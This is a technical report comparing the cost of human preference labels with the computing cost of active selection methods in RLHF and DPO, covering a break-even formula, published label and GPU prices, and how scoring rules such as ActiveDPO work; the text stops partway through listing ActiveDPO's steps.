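# Computing cost against human labelling cost in preference-based alignment

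## Preference labels, candidate pairs and the break-even condition

Preference-based alignment trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers first train the model to predict text, then to imitate good answers that people have written, and only then on comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives two reasons for this last step. A model that has had only the earlier training may still mislead its users or answer unsafely, and people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

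Each comparison costs money because a person has to read both answers and choose between them. A developer can also pay for computing to select which comparisons to have labelled, in the hope of needing fewer. This saves money only if the labels avoided would have cost more than the computing.

### From comparisons to scores

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. A user asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL replies "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so it is worth checking a recent source. The user prefers the second answer. That judgement is a preference label, one verdict on which of two responses to the same prompt is better. A candidate pair is a prompt with two responses that nobody has yet compared.

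Facts largely settle this case, but in other comparisons there are often none to appeal to. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training with human feedback, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different commercial model, and asks which is better. Some annotation forms let people say how much better, on a scale of five or eight points, but according to Lambert almost everyone reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

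The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns such choices into numbers. It gives each response a hidden score, u, and assumes that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Adding the same amount to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. To fit the model, a developer adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log P(winner beats loser) summed over all the labels.

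The formula also contains the main reason for thinking that some labels are worth more than others. In this fitting, the push that a label gives to the gap between two scores is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability that the current scores already gave to the outcome. A result that the scores put at 95% gives a push of 0.05, and one that they put at 50% gives a push of 0.5, ten times as much. (The argument has a hole in it. A pair may stand at 50% because the two answers really are equally good, and then the label is a coin toss.)

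Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the formula in two stages. Developers first take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it on the labels. The resulting reward model can score responses that no person has read. Developers then train the language model itself. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, known as the reference model, reduces the risk that training exploits the reward model's mistakes.

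Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model, thanks to a piece of algebra. Under the penalised objective of RLHF, the best possible language model gives each response y a probability π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(u(y)/β), where π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference model and β is the strength of the penalty. Solving that for the score gives

u(y) = β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a term that is the same for every response to the prompt.

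The Bradley-Terry formula contains only a difference of scores, so the common term cancels. The remaining expression depends only on the probabilities under the two language models, and a developer can train on it directly. Training on a label raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. RLHF and DPO therefore use the same data, a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, and the price of a label affects both equally.

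### The selection loop

In the simplest arrangement, a developer collects all the labels once and trains on that fixed set. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) calls this offline RLHF and contrasts it with online RLHF, in which the developer collects new labels on the model's responses as it improves. Each time, the developer must decide which responses to have labelled.

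*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual loop. Each round starts with a large random batch of prompts, and the current model generates a pair of responses to each. A scoring rule ranks the pairs, annotators label the top-ranked ones, and the model is trained on those labels. The next round uses the updated model. A selection method is a rule that scores candidate pairs and decides which go to the annotators. Random selection, which picks pairs uniformly without scoring them, is the baseline for all selection methods.

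In each round of their *ActiveDPO* experiments, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 prompts and generated three responses to each, giving three pairs per prompt and 3,000 candidate pairs in total. They scored every pair using gradients of the model under training, and obtained labels for 50 from a reward model standing in for human annotators. The other 2,950 pairs used computing but yielded no label.

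A scoring rule ranks candidate pairs by how much a label on each would teach the model. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind generated sixteen responses to a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative in sentiment. Their method scores each pair by how much an ensemble of 100 small scoring networks disagrees about which response would win. The networks disagreed least about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", a pair whose label would teach the model almost nothing, and most about "positive" and "Neutral". The loop recomputes the scores each round because new labels can settle comparisons that were uncertain earlier.

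All of this happens before the developer pays for a label. A neighbouring literature deals with pairs that already have one, and asks which to keep, drop or weight more heavily in training. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies such weighting to the data for reward models. Filtering of this sort can produce a better model: in the experiments of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), almost all the popular open preference datasets put together did not outperform the team's own curated mixture as training data for a reward model. But the money for the labels has gone by then, and the only bill left to reduce is the one for training. The simplest test is whether the rule has to know which response won. If it does, it cannot choose what to buy. (That an experiment runs on an already labelled dataset proves nothing either way, since researchers commonly hide the labels and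 reveal each one only when the method asks for it.)

### What the label-saving factor measures

Four quantities describe the exchange.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| g | label-saving factor | Labels needed under random selection, divided by labels needed under the selection method, at equal model quality |
| r | candidates per label | Candidate pairs scored for each pair labelled |
| s | scoring cost | Computing cost, in dollars, of generating and scoring one candidate pair |
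| c | label price | Everything paid for one usable label, including quality control |

In the *ActiveDPO* experiment, r is 3,000/50, or 60. In the DeepMind experiment, sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs for each one labelled, so r is 120. Spreading the cost of writing those sixteen responses over 120 pairs makes s small.

Most experiments do not report the factor g, so it needs more care. An invented learning curve can serve as an example. It measures quality as a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

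| Labels bought | Win rate, random selection | Win rate, selection method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58% | 64% |
| 2,000 | 64% | 68% |
| 4,000 | 68% | 70% |
| 8,000 | 70% | 71% |

Random selection reaches 70% with 8,000 labels and the selection method reaches it with 4,000, so g is 2. It is also 2 at 64% and at 68%. On a graph with the number of labels on a logarithmic horizontal axis, the method's curve is the random curve shifted left by a fixed distance, which represents g. The vertical distance between the curves, which is the method's lead in score for the same number of labels, shrinks from six points to one as the curves flatten, while g stays the same. A larger lead does not mean more labels saved. The six-point lead at 1,000 labels corresponds to a saving of 1,000 labels, and the two-point lead at 4,000 corresponds to a saving of 4,000.

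*On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* (Mussmann and Liang, 2018) calls the same ratio data efficiency. *The Speed-up Factor* (Kath, Gouvêa and Sonntag, 2026) uses its inverse, the fraction of the random labels that a method needs, so a value of 0.5 there is a g of 2. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Carvalho Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) reports 33% to 68% fewer preference labels, which is a g of about 1.5 to 3.1. A graph in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) comes close to plotting g, with the number of labels that the paper's best method needed for each level of performance on one axis and the number that rival methods needed on the other.

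Few papers make such measurements. Kath and colleagues reviewed eight years of papers, mostly from six large AI conferences, and found 306 that tested a selection method. Of these, 169 compared final performance at a fixed number of labels, and only 26 compared the number of labels needed to reach a fixed performance. Only 57 measured how long the selection took to compute. *ActiveDPO* and *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) both fix the number of labels. A reader can often recover g from such papers if they include full learning curves, as 271 of the 306 do, but not from a single pair of final scores.

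A large saving can also be measured against the wrong baseline. Asghari and colleagues used fewer than 20,000 labels to match an offline RLHF model that had needed 200,000. That ratio of more than 10 is not g, because it combines the gain from collecting labels in rounds with the gain from choosing pairs well. To isolate the gain from selection, the baseline would have to be their own online algorithm that picks two of the sixteen responses at random.

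The value of g depends on the data as well as the method. Mussmann and Liang tested uncertainty sampling, which asks for labels on the cases closest to the model's decision boundary, on two artificial classification problems. With two well-separated clusters of points, it needed about 200 labels where random selection needed about 1,000, so g was about 5. With overlapping clusters, g was below 1.1. They also showed that, for logistic regression under fairly strong assumptions, g settles between 1/(4E) and 1/(2E) as the number of labels grows, where E is the error rate that would remain even with unlimited labels. An E of 5% gives a g of 5 to 10, and an E of 25% gives 1 to 2. Preference labels are noisy, which would put them nearer the second case, though a theorem about logistic regression is only weak evidence about language models. g can also fall below 1. One method that Kath and colleagues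 tried on a news-classification task needed 83% more labels than random selection, a g of about 0.55.

### The break-even condition

Suppose that a developer reaches the desired quality after buying n labels with a selection method. The labels cost n·c. Generating and scoring the candidates costs n·r·s. There is also a fixed set-up cost, F, which covers such things as the engineers' time to build and test the scoring code. Random selection would have reached the same quality with g·n labels, at a cost of g·n·c. Selection therefore pays when

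g·n·c > n·c + n·r·s + F,

and dividing both sides by n·c gives

g > 1 + (r·s + F/n) / c.

The fraction on the right is the computing and set-up cost per label divided by the label's price. If it is 0.15, the method has to beat random selection by more than 15% in labels to save money.

In an invented example, each label costs $2 and each candidate costs one cent to score, with 20 candidates scored per label, a set-up cost of $1,000 and 10,000 labels bought. Scoring adds $0.20 per label and set-up adds $0.10, so g must exceed 1 + 0.30/2, or 1.15. If g is 1.5, the selection method costs $23,000 in all, while random selection would need 15,000 labels and cost $30,000. If the label price falls to ten cents, as it might if a language model gave the verdicts, the threshold rises to 4, and the same method costs $4,000 against $1,500 for random selection. The threshold is also higher for small projects.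 With labels at $2 but only 500 to buy, set-up alone adds $2 per label, and g must exceed 2.1.

The condition omits two costs of random selection, generating the pairs to be labelled and training on more of them, so its threshold is slightly too strict. Omitting the cost of retraining between rounds has the opposite effect if the developer would not otherwise have retrained, so that cost belongs in F.

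Using a single price c is a more serious simplification, because pairs that are hard for a model to separate may take people longer to judge. In *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, a study of grammatical tagging, Haertel, Ringger and colleagues found that the best selection method depended on how they measured annotation cost. If selected pairs cost 20% more to label than random ones, the 1 in the condition becomes 1.2, and the threshold in the first example rises from 1.15 to 1.35.

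The value of c and the hourly cost of the computing behind s come from price records. Each algorithm determines how much computing s and F involve, and the developer chooses r. Estimating g requires experiments.

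## What a preference label costs and what computing costs

The label price c in the break-even condition is hard to look up because large developers rarely disclose what they pay annotators. The available figures come from researchers' estimates, a few itemised bills from small studies and the web pages of companies that sell labels. Computing is easier to price because several firms publish indices of rental prices for GPUs, the kind of chip on which language models run.

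### Published prices for a comparison

An early estimate of the cost of a human label, reused in later papers, comes from Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024). In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, they estimated how much a developer would save by replacing human annotators with a language model. They based the human cost on Google Cloud's 2023 prices for text classification, which were $90 to $129 per thousand units of 50 words, or about $0.11 per unit on average. A Reddit post and two candidate summaries averaged 304 words in total, which gives $0.67 per label. They note that this excludes annotator training and the difference between crowd and expert rates.

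Pricing by the word also makes the cost of a label depend on the length of the text being compared. At the same rate, a comparison of two 400-word answers to a 50-word question would cost about $1.87. The $0.67 figure is for short summaries, so it is probably too low for the long answers of current chat models.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, give ¥6.3 per pair, with three annotators judging each pair. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is roughly $0.90 per pair and $0.30 per judgement. (They add that ranking nine responses to one prompt, which makes 36 pairs, costs about ¥150. At ¥6.3 per pair it would cost ¥227. The per-pair price is the one to use, since the other figure derives from it.)

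The best recent figure comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which estimated in July 2025 that each pair annotated for its own project had cost between $0.10 and $0.70. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the paper's authors, did the work, spending between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for roughly nine months. If the project didn't pay for the authors' time, an outside buyer would pay more than this range suggests.

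Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) give a higher figure in *Human or Synthetic?*, published in November, which compares what a fixed budget buys in human and in machine-made preference data. They base their price per human sample on a 2022 project by Ganguli and colleagues, who reported spending at least $60,000 on crowdworkers. Dividing that total by the 39,000 samples in the project's paper gives about $1.55, and dividing it by the 45,000 in the public release gives about $1.30. Banerjee and colleagues use $1.30, and describe it as what a developer would plausibly pay to commission such data again, counting only annotators' labour. The figure is therefore based on wages paid in 2022 and on a total reported as a minimum.

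Wages offer a rough check on these prices. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, paid workers on the crowdwork platform Prolific £9 an hour, or about $12. At that wage, the ten seconds to five minutes that the Skywork annotators needed would cost between 3 cents and $1.00. Most of the published prices are within or just above that range, which is some evidence that they are of the right order of magnitude.

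Companies that sell labels quote higher figures than labour estimates. Digital Divide Data puts general comparisons at well under a dollar to several dollars each. AfterQuery, another vendor, cites estimates from unnamed sources of several dollars for a single high-quality comparison. Both companies have a commercial interest in these figures, but vendor prices should be higher than labour estimates because they cover recruitment, management and profit as well as wages.

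There is almost no public data on what specialist preference labels cost. Digital Divide Data says only that legal, medical and financial comparisons can cost substantially more than general ones. In a hypothetical case, a doctor or lawyer paid $60 an hour who spends ten minutes on a pair would cost $10 before any fees. Estimates of $100 per item also circulate, but they are for a different kind of work, discussed with the industry totals below.

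### What the fee leaves out

The researchers in the TikTok study also itemised their labelling costs. They obtained 5,000 labels for $416, or 8.3 cents each. These labels classified short comments, so the price per label is no guide to the price of comparing two answers, but the breakdown of costs is informative.

| Item | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Screening test, 20 minutes | £18 | 6% |
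| Pilot, 60 minutes | £54 | 17% |
| Main annotation, 3 hours | £162 | 52% |
| Platform fee | £77.92 | 25% |

Pay for the main session was only about half of the total cost. Multiplying the hourly wage by the length of that session would have underestimated the cost of a label by nearly a factor of two.

Some of the labels that a developer pays for are then unusable. The researchers in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected 972 preference judgements and discarded 151 of them because the response pair was incomplete, the annotator had failed an attention check or something else about the annotator's behaviour looked wrong. That is 15.5% of the total. If the developer has to pay for rejected work, each remaining label costs 18% more than the nominal price. (Some platforms let a buyer refuse payment for failed checks, and then the loss is smaller.)

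Repeat labels raise the price faster than anything else on the list. Li and colleagues used three annotators per pair, which tripled the cost of a verdict. The organisers of MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, collected four judgements on every pair, two from crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Training does not always require repeat labels. In its experiments with MultiPref, *ResponseRank* (2025) trained on one randomly chosen judgement per pair, to imitate ordinary data collection, and kept the majority vote for testing. A sensible default for c therefore assumes one judgement per pair, with three as the expensive case.

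Buying labels from a vendor takes time and carries risks that the per-label price doesn't reflect. Lambert describes his experience in *Futures of the data foundry business model* (2024), an essay in his newsletter, Interconnects. A buyer first has to find a vendor with capacity, which can be hard for a newcomer, and then negotiate a contract whose default terms may forbid releasing the data. Buyer and vendor next agree on instructions, which are long documents full of corner cases. For subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and programming, the buyer must book annotators weeks ahead. Lambert has also heard several times of vendors that failed to deliver the data until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

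When Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, bought preference data in this way, delivery took six weeks. The first weeks were spent on calibration, and the team hoped to see its model improve by the fourth or fifth week, but it did not improve meaningfully. The contract was still running, so the team had to keep collecting comparisons of answers from models it had little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on data that never goes into a final model.

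That episode matters especially for selection methods, because they need labels back after every round. If a vendor delivers labels weekly for six weeks, such a method can run about six rounds, however quickly the computer scores candidates. Under a contract for a fixed volume, a method that needs only half the labels saves no money until the next contract.

Selection saves money only on costs that fall when the developer buys fewer labels, which include wages, platform fees, repeat judgements and rejected work. Writing the instructions, negotiating the contract and running a pilot cost about the same for 5,000 labels as for 10,000. A developer using random selection has to pay for them too, so they cancel out of the break-even condition. In the TikTok study, if the main session produced all 5,000 labels, leaving out the test and the pilot, along with their share of the platform fee, reduces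 the price per label from 8.3 cents to 5.8. The higher figure is right for a budget, but 5.8 cents is the one to use when deciding whether selection saves more than it costs.

The cost of a label can also depend on how the vendor charges. A pair that takes twice as long to judge costs the developer twice as much under hourly pay, but the same under a fixed fee per pair, which Digital Divide Data lists as one of the usual arrangements. Selection favours hard pairs, so it raises costs first for developers who pay by the hour. A vendor on a fixed fee would presumably notice the extra work in time and raise its fee.

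These figures are enough to estimate a middle value. Banerjee and colleagues' $1.30 covers labour. Adding a platform fee of one third, as in the TikTok study, brings it to $1.73, and allowing for a 15.5% rejection rate brings it to about $2.05. With three annotators on every pair, the total is $6.15, roughly in line with the vendors' "several dollars". This estimate combines a 2022 wage bill with overheads from two unrelated studies and isn't accurate to the cent, but it is closer to what c means than any of the published numbers alone.

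### The price of a GPU-hour

Developers usually rent computing by the chip-hour, commonly on an H100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia released in 2022, or its successor, the H200. The H100 is more than adequate for scoring candidate pairs with a model of modest size.

The composite price of an H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $3.91 at the end of 2024 and $2.79 in July 2025, then stayed almost flat until March 2026. These figures come from the price history in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry.

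Contract prices, however, were rising by then. Developers pay less per hour if they commit to a full year, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts that price at $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, a rise of almost 40%. Most observers had expected prices to fall as newer, more efficient chips arrived, but demand from coding agents, open-weight models, and image and video generation absorbed the supply. According to the same firm, on-demand H100s, which customers rent by the hour without commitment, were sold out from February.

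Posted prices followed later in the year. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports rental prices from Ornn, a platform for trading computing capacity, of $3.28 for an H100 on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month before, and $4.56 for an H200. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites an analysis of Ornn's data by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found that rental prices had risen since January by 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100.

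Nebius, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, then raised its on-demand rates from 1 October. An H100 went from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour and an H200 from $4.50 to $5.40, according to a customer letter that users shared online and Asianet Newsable cited in *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices; Peers IREN, CRWV Jump*. Nebius confirmed increases of 17% to 21%, its second rise in three months, according to CNA's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*.

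The reported price also depends on whether an index measures transactions or advertised rates. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 a transaction index stood at $2.74 for an H100-hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was 29% higher, at $3.53. According to SemiAnalysis, such gaps arise because most rental takes place under contracts of six months or more, at privately negotiated prices. Providers leave their posted prices unchanged for long periods, then change them abruptly when too few or too many of their machines are rented.

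The price of computing depends on the developer. Developers score candidate pairs in bursts, before each batch goes to the annotators. A laboratory that already has GPUs under contract can fit these bursts in at the contract price, while a small team that rents GPUs only for this work pays closer to the advertised rate.

### What an hour of computing buys

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) compare the two costs in *Balancing the Budget* to justify ignoring the cost of training. They study how to divide an annotation budget between example answers and preference labels. They report in an appendix that an L40S, a cheaper Nvidia GPU than the H100, rented for about $1.75 an hour in early 2025. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on 10,000 examples of school mathematics took about an hour on one L40S. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead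 of the whole model. They cite an estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per annotated example.

They give the computing cost as $0.00001 per example, but dividing their own inputs, $1.75 by 10,000, gives $0.000175, which is 17.5 times as much.

The correction doesn't change Raghavendra and colleagues' conclusion about human annotation. One human annotation still costs as much as fine-tuning on roughly 2,900 to 5,700 examples, and the hour of computing costs as much as two or three annotations. Even trial and error is cheap by comparison. They carried out more than a thousand training runs for the paper, and a thousand one-hour runs would cost $1,750, the price of 1,750 to 3,500 human annotations. The difference is much smaller for annotation by a language model, which they price at between a tenth of a cent and one cent. At the bottom of that range, one annotation costs about six times as much as fine-tuning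 on one example, compared with a hundred times under their own figure.

The comparison has limits on both sides. Elsewhere in the paper, $0.50 to $1.00 is the cost of a written example and the price of a preference label is Lee and colleagues' $0.67, so the range is not strictly a price for preference labels. On the computing side, the experiment uses a small model, short texts and the cheapest common form of fine-tuning. Raghavendra and colleagues kept to models below ten billion parameters partly so that they could ignore the training cost, and they leave larger models to future work. Selection also uses its GPU-hours to generate and score candidates, not to fine-tune. The appendix therefore shows that computing is cheap relative to human work in one small case, and s has to come from the selection methods themselves.

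### Industry totals

Zhu and Kang make a much broader claim in a blog post, *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They compared the total estimated 2024 revenue of the main labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the total reported computing cost of training six leading models of that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The estimated revenue was about 3.1 times the computing cost.

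The two totals differ in scope. The computing total counts only each model's final training run, as Zhu and Kang state in their footnotes, and leaves out earlier experiments and the cost of building data centres. The labelling total counts everything the companies sold, to any customer. Lambert divides the human work that language-model developers buy into instructions, preferences and evaluations, and the break-even condition concerns only preferences. Nobody has published the share spent on them. The ratio of the labelling total to the computing total can therefore be above 1 without showing which costs a developer more at the margin.

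Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3. They attribute the growth in labelling costs largely to Mercor, whose annual recurring revenue reportedly rose from $1 million to $100 million. The factor of 88 cannot apply to the whole market, because Scale AI alone took in about $870 million and Mercor added only $99 million.

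Zhu and Kang also compare computing and labelling costs for two individual models, assuming that human labelling would have cost $100 per example. Training SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, took $360 of computing and 600 examples. Labelling those examples would have cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the computing. Reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, took about $500,000 of computing and about 140,000 examples, which would have cost $14 million to label. When they lower the assumed price to $10 per example, labelling still costs about 17 times as much as computing for SkyRL-SQL and about 3 times as much for MiniMax-M1.

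Ten dollars is still far more than a crowdworker's comparison costs. The price per example at which labelling and computing would cost the same is more informative, and it can be calculated directly from their data.

| Model | Computing | Examples | Price at which the two are equal | Labelling ÷ computing at $100 | At $2.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkyRL-SQL | $360 | 600 | $0.60 | 167 | 3.4 |
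| MiniMax-M1 | $500,000 | 140,000 | $3.57 | 28 | 0.6 |

At the middle value for a preference label, SkyRL-SQL's data would still cost more than its computing, but by a factor of 3 instead of 167, and MiniMax-M1's data would cost less than its computing. The examples in these datasets were problems with answers that a computer can check, which take expertise to write. At $60 an hour, $100 buys an hour and forty minutes of a specialist's time, which is believable for writing and checking a hard problem but much less so for choosing between two finished answers.

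Later revenue figures are piecemeal. Scale AI expected to more than double its sales to $2 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report that Zhu and Kang quote, and AfterQuery has announced annualised revenue above $100 million. Companies are clearly spending more on human data than before, but it is unclear from these figures how much of the money goes on preference labels or whether the price per label has changed.

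OpenAI expected to spend more than $9 billion on training in 2025 and as much as $19 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. The 2025 figure is over four times the sales that Scale AI hoped to make from all its customers that year. Another report in The Decoder, citing internal documents seen by The Information, puts OpenAI's projected spending on training and running models through 2030 at $665 billion, with nearly $440 billion of it going to training. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* mentions a much smaller forecast for acquiring training data, $500 million in one year, falling to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade. It is unclear which year the $500 million belongs to, and it may include licences for published text. If the year was 2025, the data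 forecast was about an eighteenth of the expected spending on training.

One estimate puts the cost of human data above that of the final training runs of 2024, and another puts it at a small fraction of a laboratory's whole computing budget. The two can both be correct, but neither shows whether selection is worth its cost, because a developer who scores candidate pairs does not buy another frontier training run.

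### Values for the break-even condition

The table below lists the prices. The high and low values for an H100-hour differ by a factor of less than two, and those for a preference label by a factor of about sixty, so most of the uncertainty in comparing them comes from the label price. At the middle prices, one label costs the same as 35 minutes of H100 time. This falls to 80 seconds with the cheapest label and the most expensive GPU, and rises to a little over two and a half hours with the most expensive label and the cheapest GPU.

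| Quantity | Level | Value | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label price, c | Low | $0.10 | July 2025 | Bottom of the range in *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| | Middle | $2.05 | Wages of 2022, overheads of 2026 | Banerjee and colleagues' $1.30, plus a platform fee and rejected work |
| | High | $6.15 | As above | The middle value with three annotators per pair |
| | Specialist | $10 to $100 | No dated price | An invented ten minutes at $60 an hour; Zhu and Kang's assumption |
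| H100-hour | Low | $2.35 | March 2026 | One-year contract, SemiAnalysis |
| | Middle | $3.53 | October 2026 | Median advertised rate, EconoTimes |
| | High | $4.50 | October 2026 | Nebius, on demand |
| H200-hour | Middle | $4.56 | September 2026 | Ornn |
| | High | $5.40 | October 2026 | Nebius, on demand |

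## How selection methods score candidates, and where their computing goes

The scoring cost s depends mainly on how much of a language model has to run for each candidate pair. The usual unit is the operation, a single multiplication or addition. Running a model over a text, known as a forward pass, takes about two operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. For a model with seven billion parameters and a response of 500 tokens, that comes to 7 × 10¹² operations. (Prompts add tokens of their own, so real counts are higher.)

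Random selection avoids this cost, and has to generate only the responses that annotators will read.

### Scores from forward passes

The cheapest scores use the probabilities that a language model assigns to its own responses. Oh and colleagues tested a rule of this kind, taken from Muldrew and colleagues' work on active preference learning. It starts by ranking prompts by entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's possible responses are. For M sampled responses to a prompt x, the estimate is

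H(x) ≈ −(1/M) · [log π(y₁|x) + … + log π(y_M|x)],

so a prompt scores highly if its responses were improbable under the model. Among the prompts with the highest entropy, the rule then selects the pairs with the largest reward margin, |r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)|, where r is the score that DPO implies for a response, β · log(π/π_ref).

As written, the entropy estimate grows with the length of the responses, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. Suppose one prompt gets 400-token answers with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, and another gets 100-token answers with an average of −1. The estimates are 200 and 100, so the prompt with long answers ranks first, even though the model was less certain per token in the short answers.

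*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) also uses the term "entropy", but for the uncertainty in the comparison's outcome. It is calculated as −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), where p is the Bradley-Terry probability that the first response wins. This value is highest when p is 50%, so the method selects pairs whose current scores are closest, whereas the margin rule selects pairs whose scores are furthest apart.

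Shen and colleagues defend the margin rule because it is aimed at finding very good responses, which a developer eventually wants from a reward model. The rule is harder to defend as a way of correcting the scores, because a label that confirms a confident prediction barely changes them. A label that contradicts a confident prediction changes them a lot, but the average change is larger than that from a pair with equal scores only if confident predictions are wrong more than half the time. Lin and colleagues give a similar explanation for the rule's uneven results in their experiments. They say it can help early on, when the scores are still poor, but later uses labels on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

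Calculating the margin requires probabilities under both the current model and the reference model, which takes two forward passes per response, or 1.4 × 10¹³ operations. A developer who stores the probabilities while generating the responses can skip one of these passes. Asghari and colleagues scored candidates by disagreement within an ensemble, which also needs only forward passes.

### Experimental design on last-layer features

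Experimental design is the branch of statistics about choosing which measurements to take when each one is expensive. To apply it here, researchers treat most of the reward model as fixed. The final layer takes a list of numbers, called the features of a prompt and response, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, according to Liu and colleagues. The Bradley-Terry model then becomes an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the features of two responses.

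Fisher information measures how precisely a set of labels determines the weights. Each comparison contributes

p(1 − p) · x xᵀ,

where x xᵀ is the matrix of products of every entry of x with every other. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.0475 for one at 95%, so a nearly certain outcome adds about a fifth as much. The matrix records which features the comparison tests. If two responses differ in only one feature, their label reveals nothing about the weights on the others.

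With many labels, the inverse of the summed matrix approximates the covariance of the estimated weights. D-optimal design chooses comparisons that maximize the determinant of this matrix, which minimizes the volume of the region of plausible weights.

In a two-feature example that leaves out p(1 − p), suppose earlier labels have produced the matrix V with 5 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its determinant is 5. Candidate a has the feature difference (2, 0) and candidate b has (0, 1). Adding a changes the diagonal to 9 and 1, with determinant 9. Adding b changes it to 5 and 2, with determinant 10. So b is the better choice, although its responses differ by half as much, because earlier labels give little information about the second feature. After b is added, another pair like it would raise the determinant only to 15, while a would raise it to 18, so a is chosen next.

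Adding a candidate multiplies the determinant by 1 + xᵀV⁻¹x, which is 1.8 for a and 2 for b at the start. Finding the best set of K comparisons is computationally intractable, so *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons* (Guo, Dy and colleagues, 2019) uses a greedy method that adds one comparison at a time, always the one with the largest xᵀV⁻¹x. This achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible gain in the logarithm of the determinant. After each choice, a standard formula updates V⁻¹ without inverting the matrix again. The paper's method also exploits the fact that the same items recur in many pairs, and it could choose from 100 million comparisons with 400 features each in under an hour, compared with more than ten days for a naive version. Selection therefore takes little computation, and most of the computation in a last-layer method goes to the forward pass that produces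 the features.

Shen and colleagues use a different shortcut. They calculate how fast the determinant would change with each pair's weight if the whole pool were included, and select the pairs with the largest values. This avoids choosing pairs one by one, but two nearly identical pairs get nearly identical values, so both can end up in the same batch.

A batch of 50 comparisons can test at most 50 of the 4,096 directions in feature space, and the determinant is zero if any direction is untested. To avoid this, Shen and colleagues' Bayesian version adds a constant to the matrix's diagonal, and another version adds the information from earlier labels. Liu and colleagues point out a more basic problem, which is that these methods rely on a local approximation to the reward model, and nobody has fully studied how good that approximation is when the model is a deep network.

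### The ActiveDPO rule

DPO has no separate reward model with a final layer of this kind. Lin and colleagues use gradients in place of features. A gradient lists, for every weight in a model, how fast some quantity changes as that weight changes. In ActiveDPO the quantity is the implicit reward, the score that DPO gives a response. The reference model is frozen and the term common to both responses cancels, so the difference between their gradients is

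x = ∇r(y₁) − ∇r(y₂) = β · [∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂)].

A label can change the gap between the two rewards if their gradients differ a lot, but it can do little if the gradients are almost the same, because any small change to the model then raises or lowers both rewards together. Scoring does not have to run the reference model, because it drops out of the calculation.

With the settings of the experiments, one round works as follows.

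1. The current model generates three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which makes 3,000 candidate pairs.
2. The program computes a gradient for each response, shortens it to 8,192 numbers and scales it to length one. It then subtracts one response's gradient from the other's to get x for each pair.
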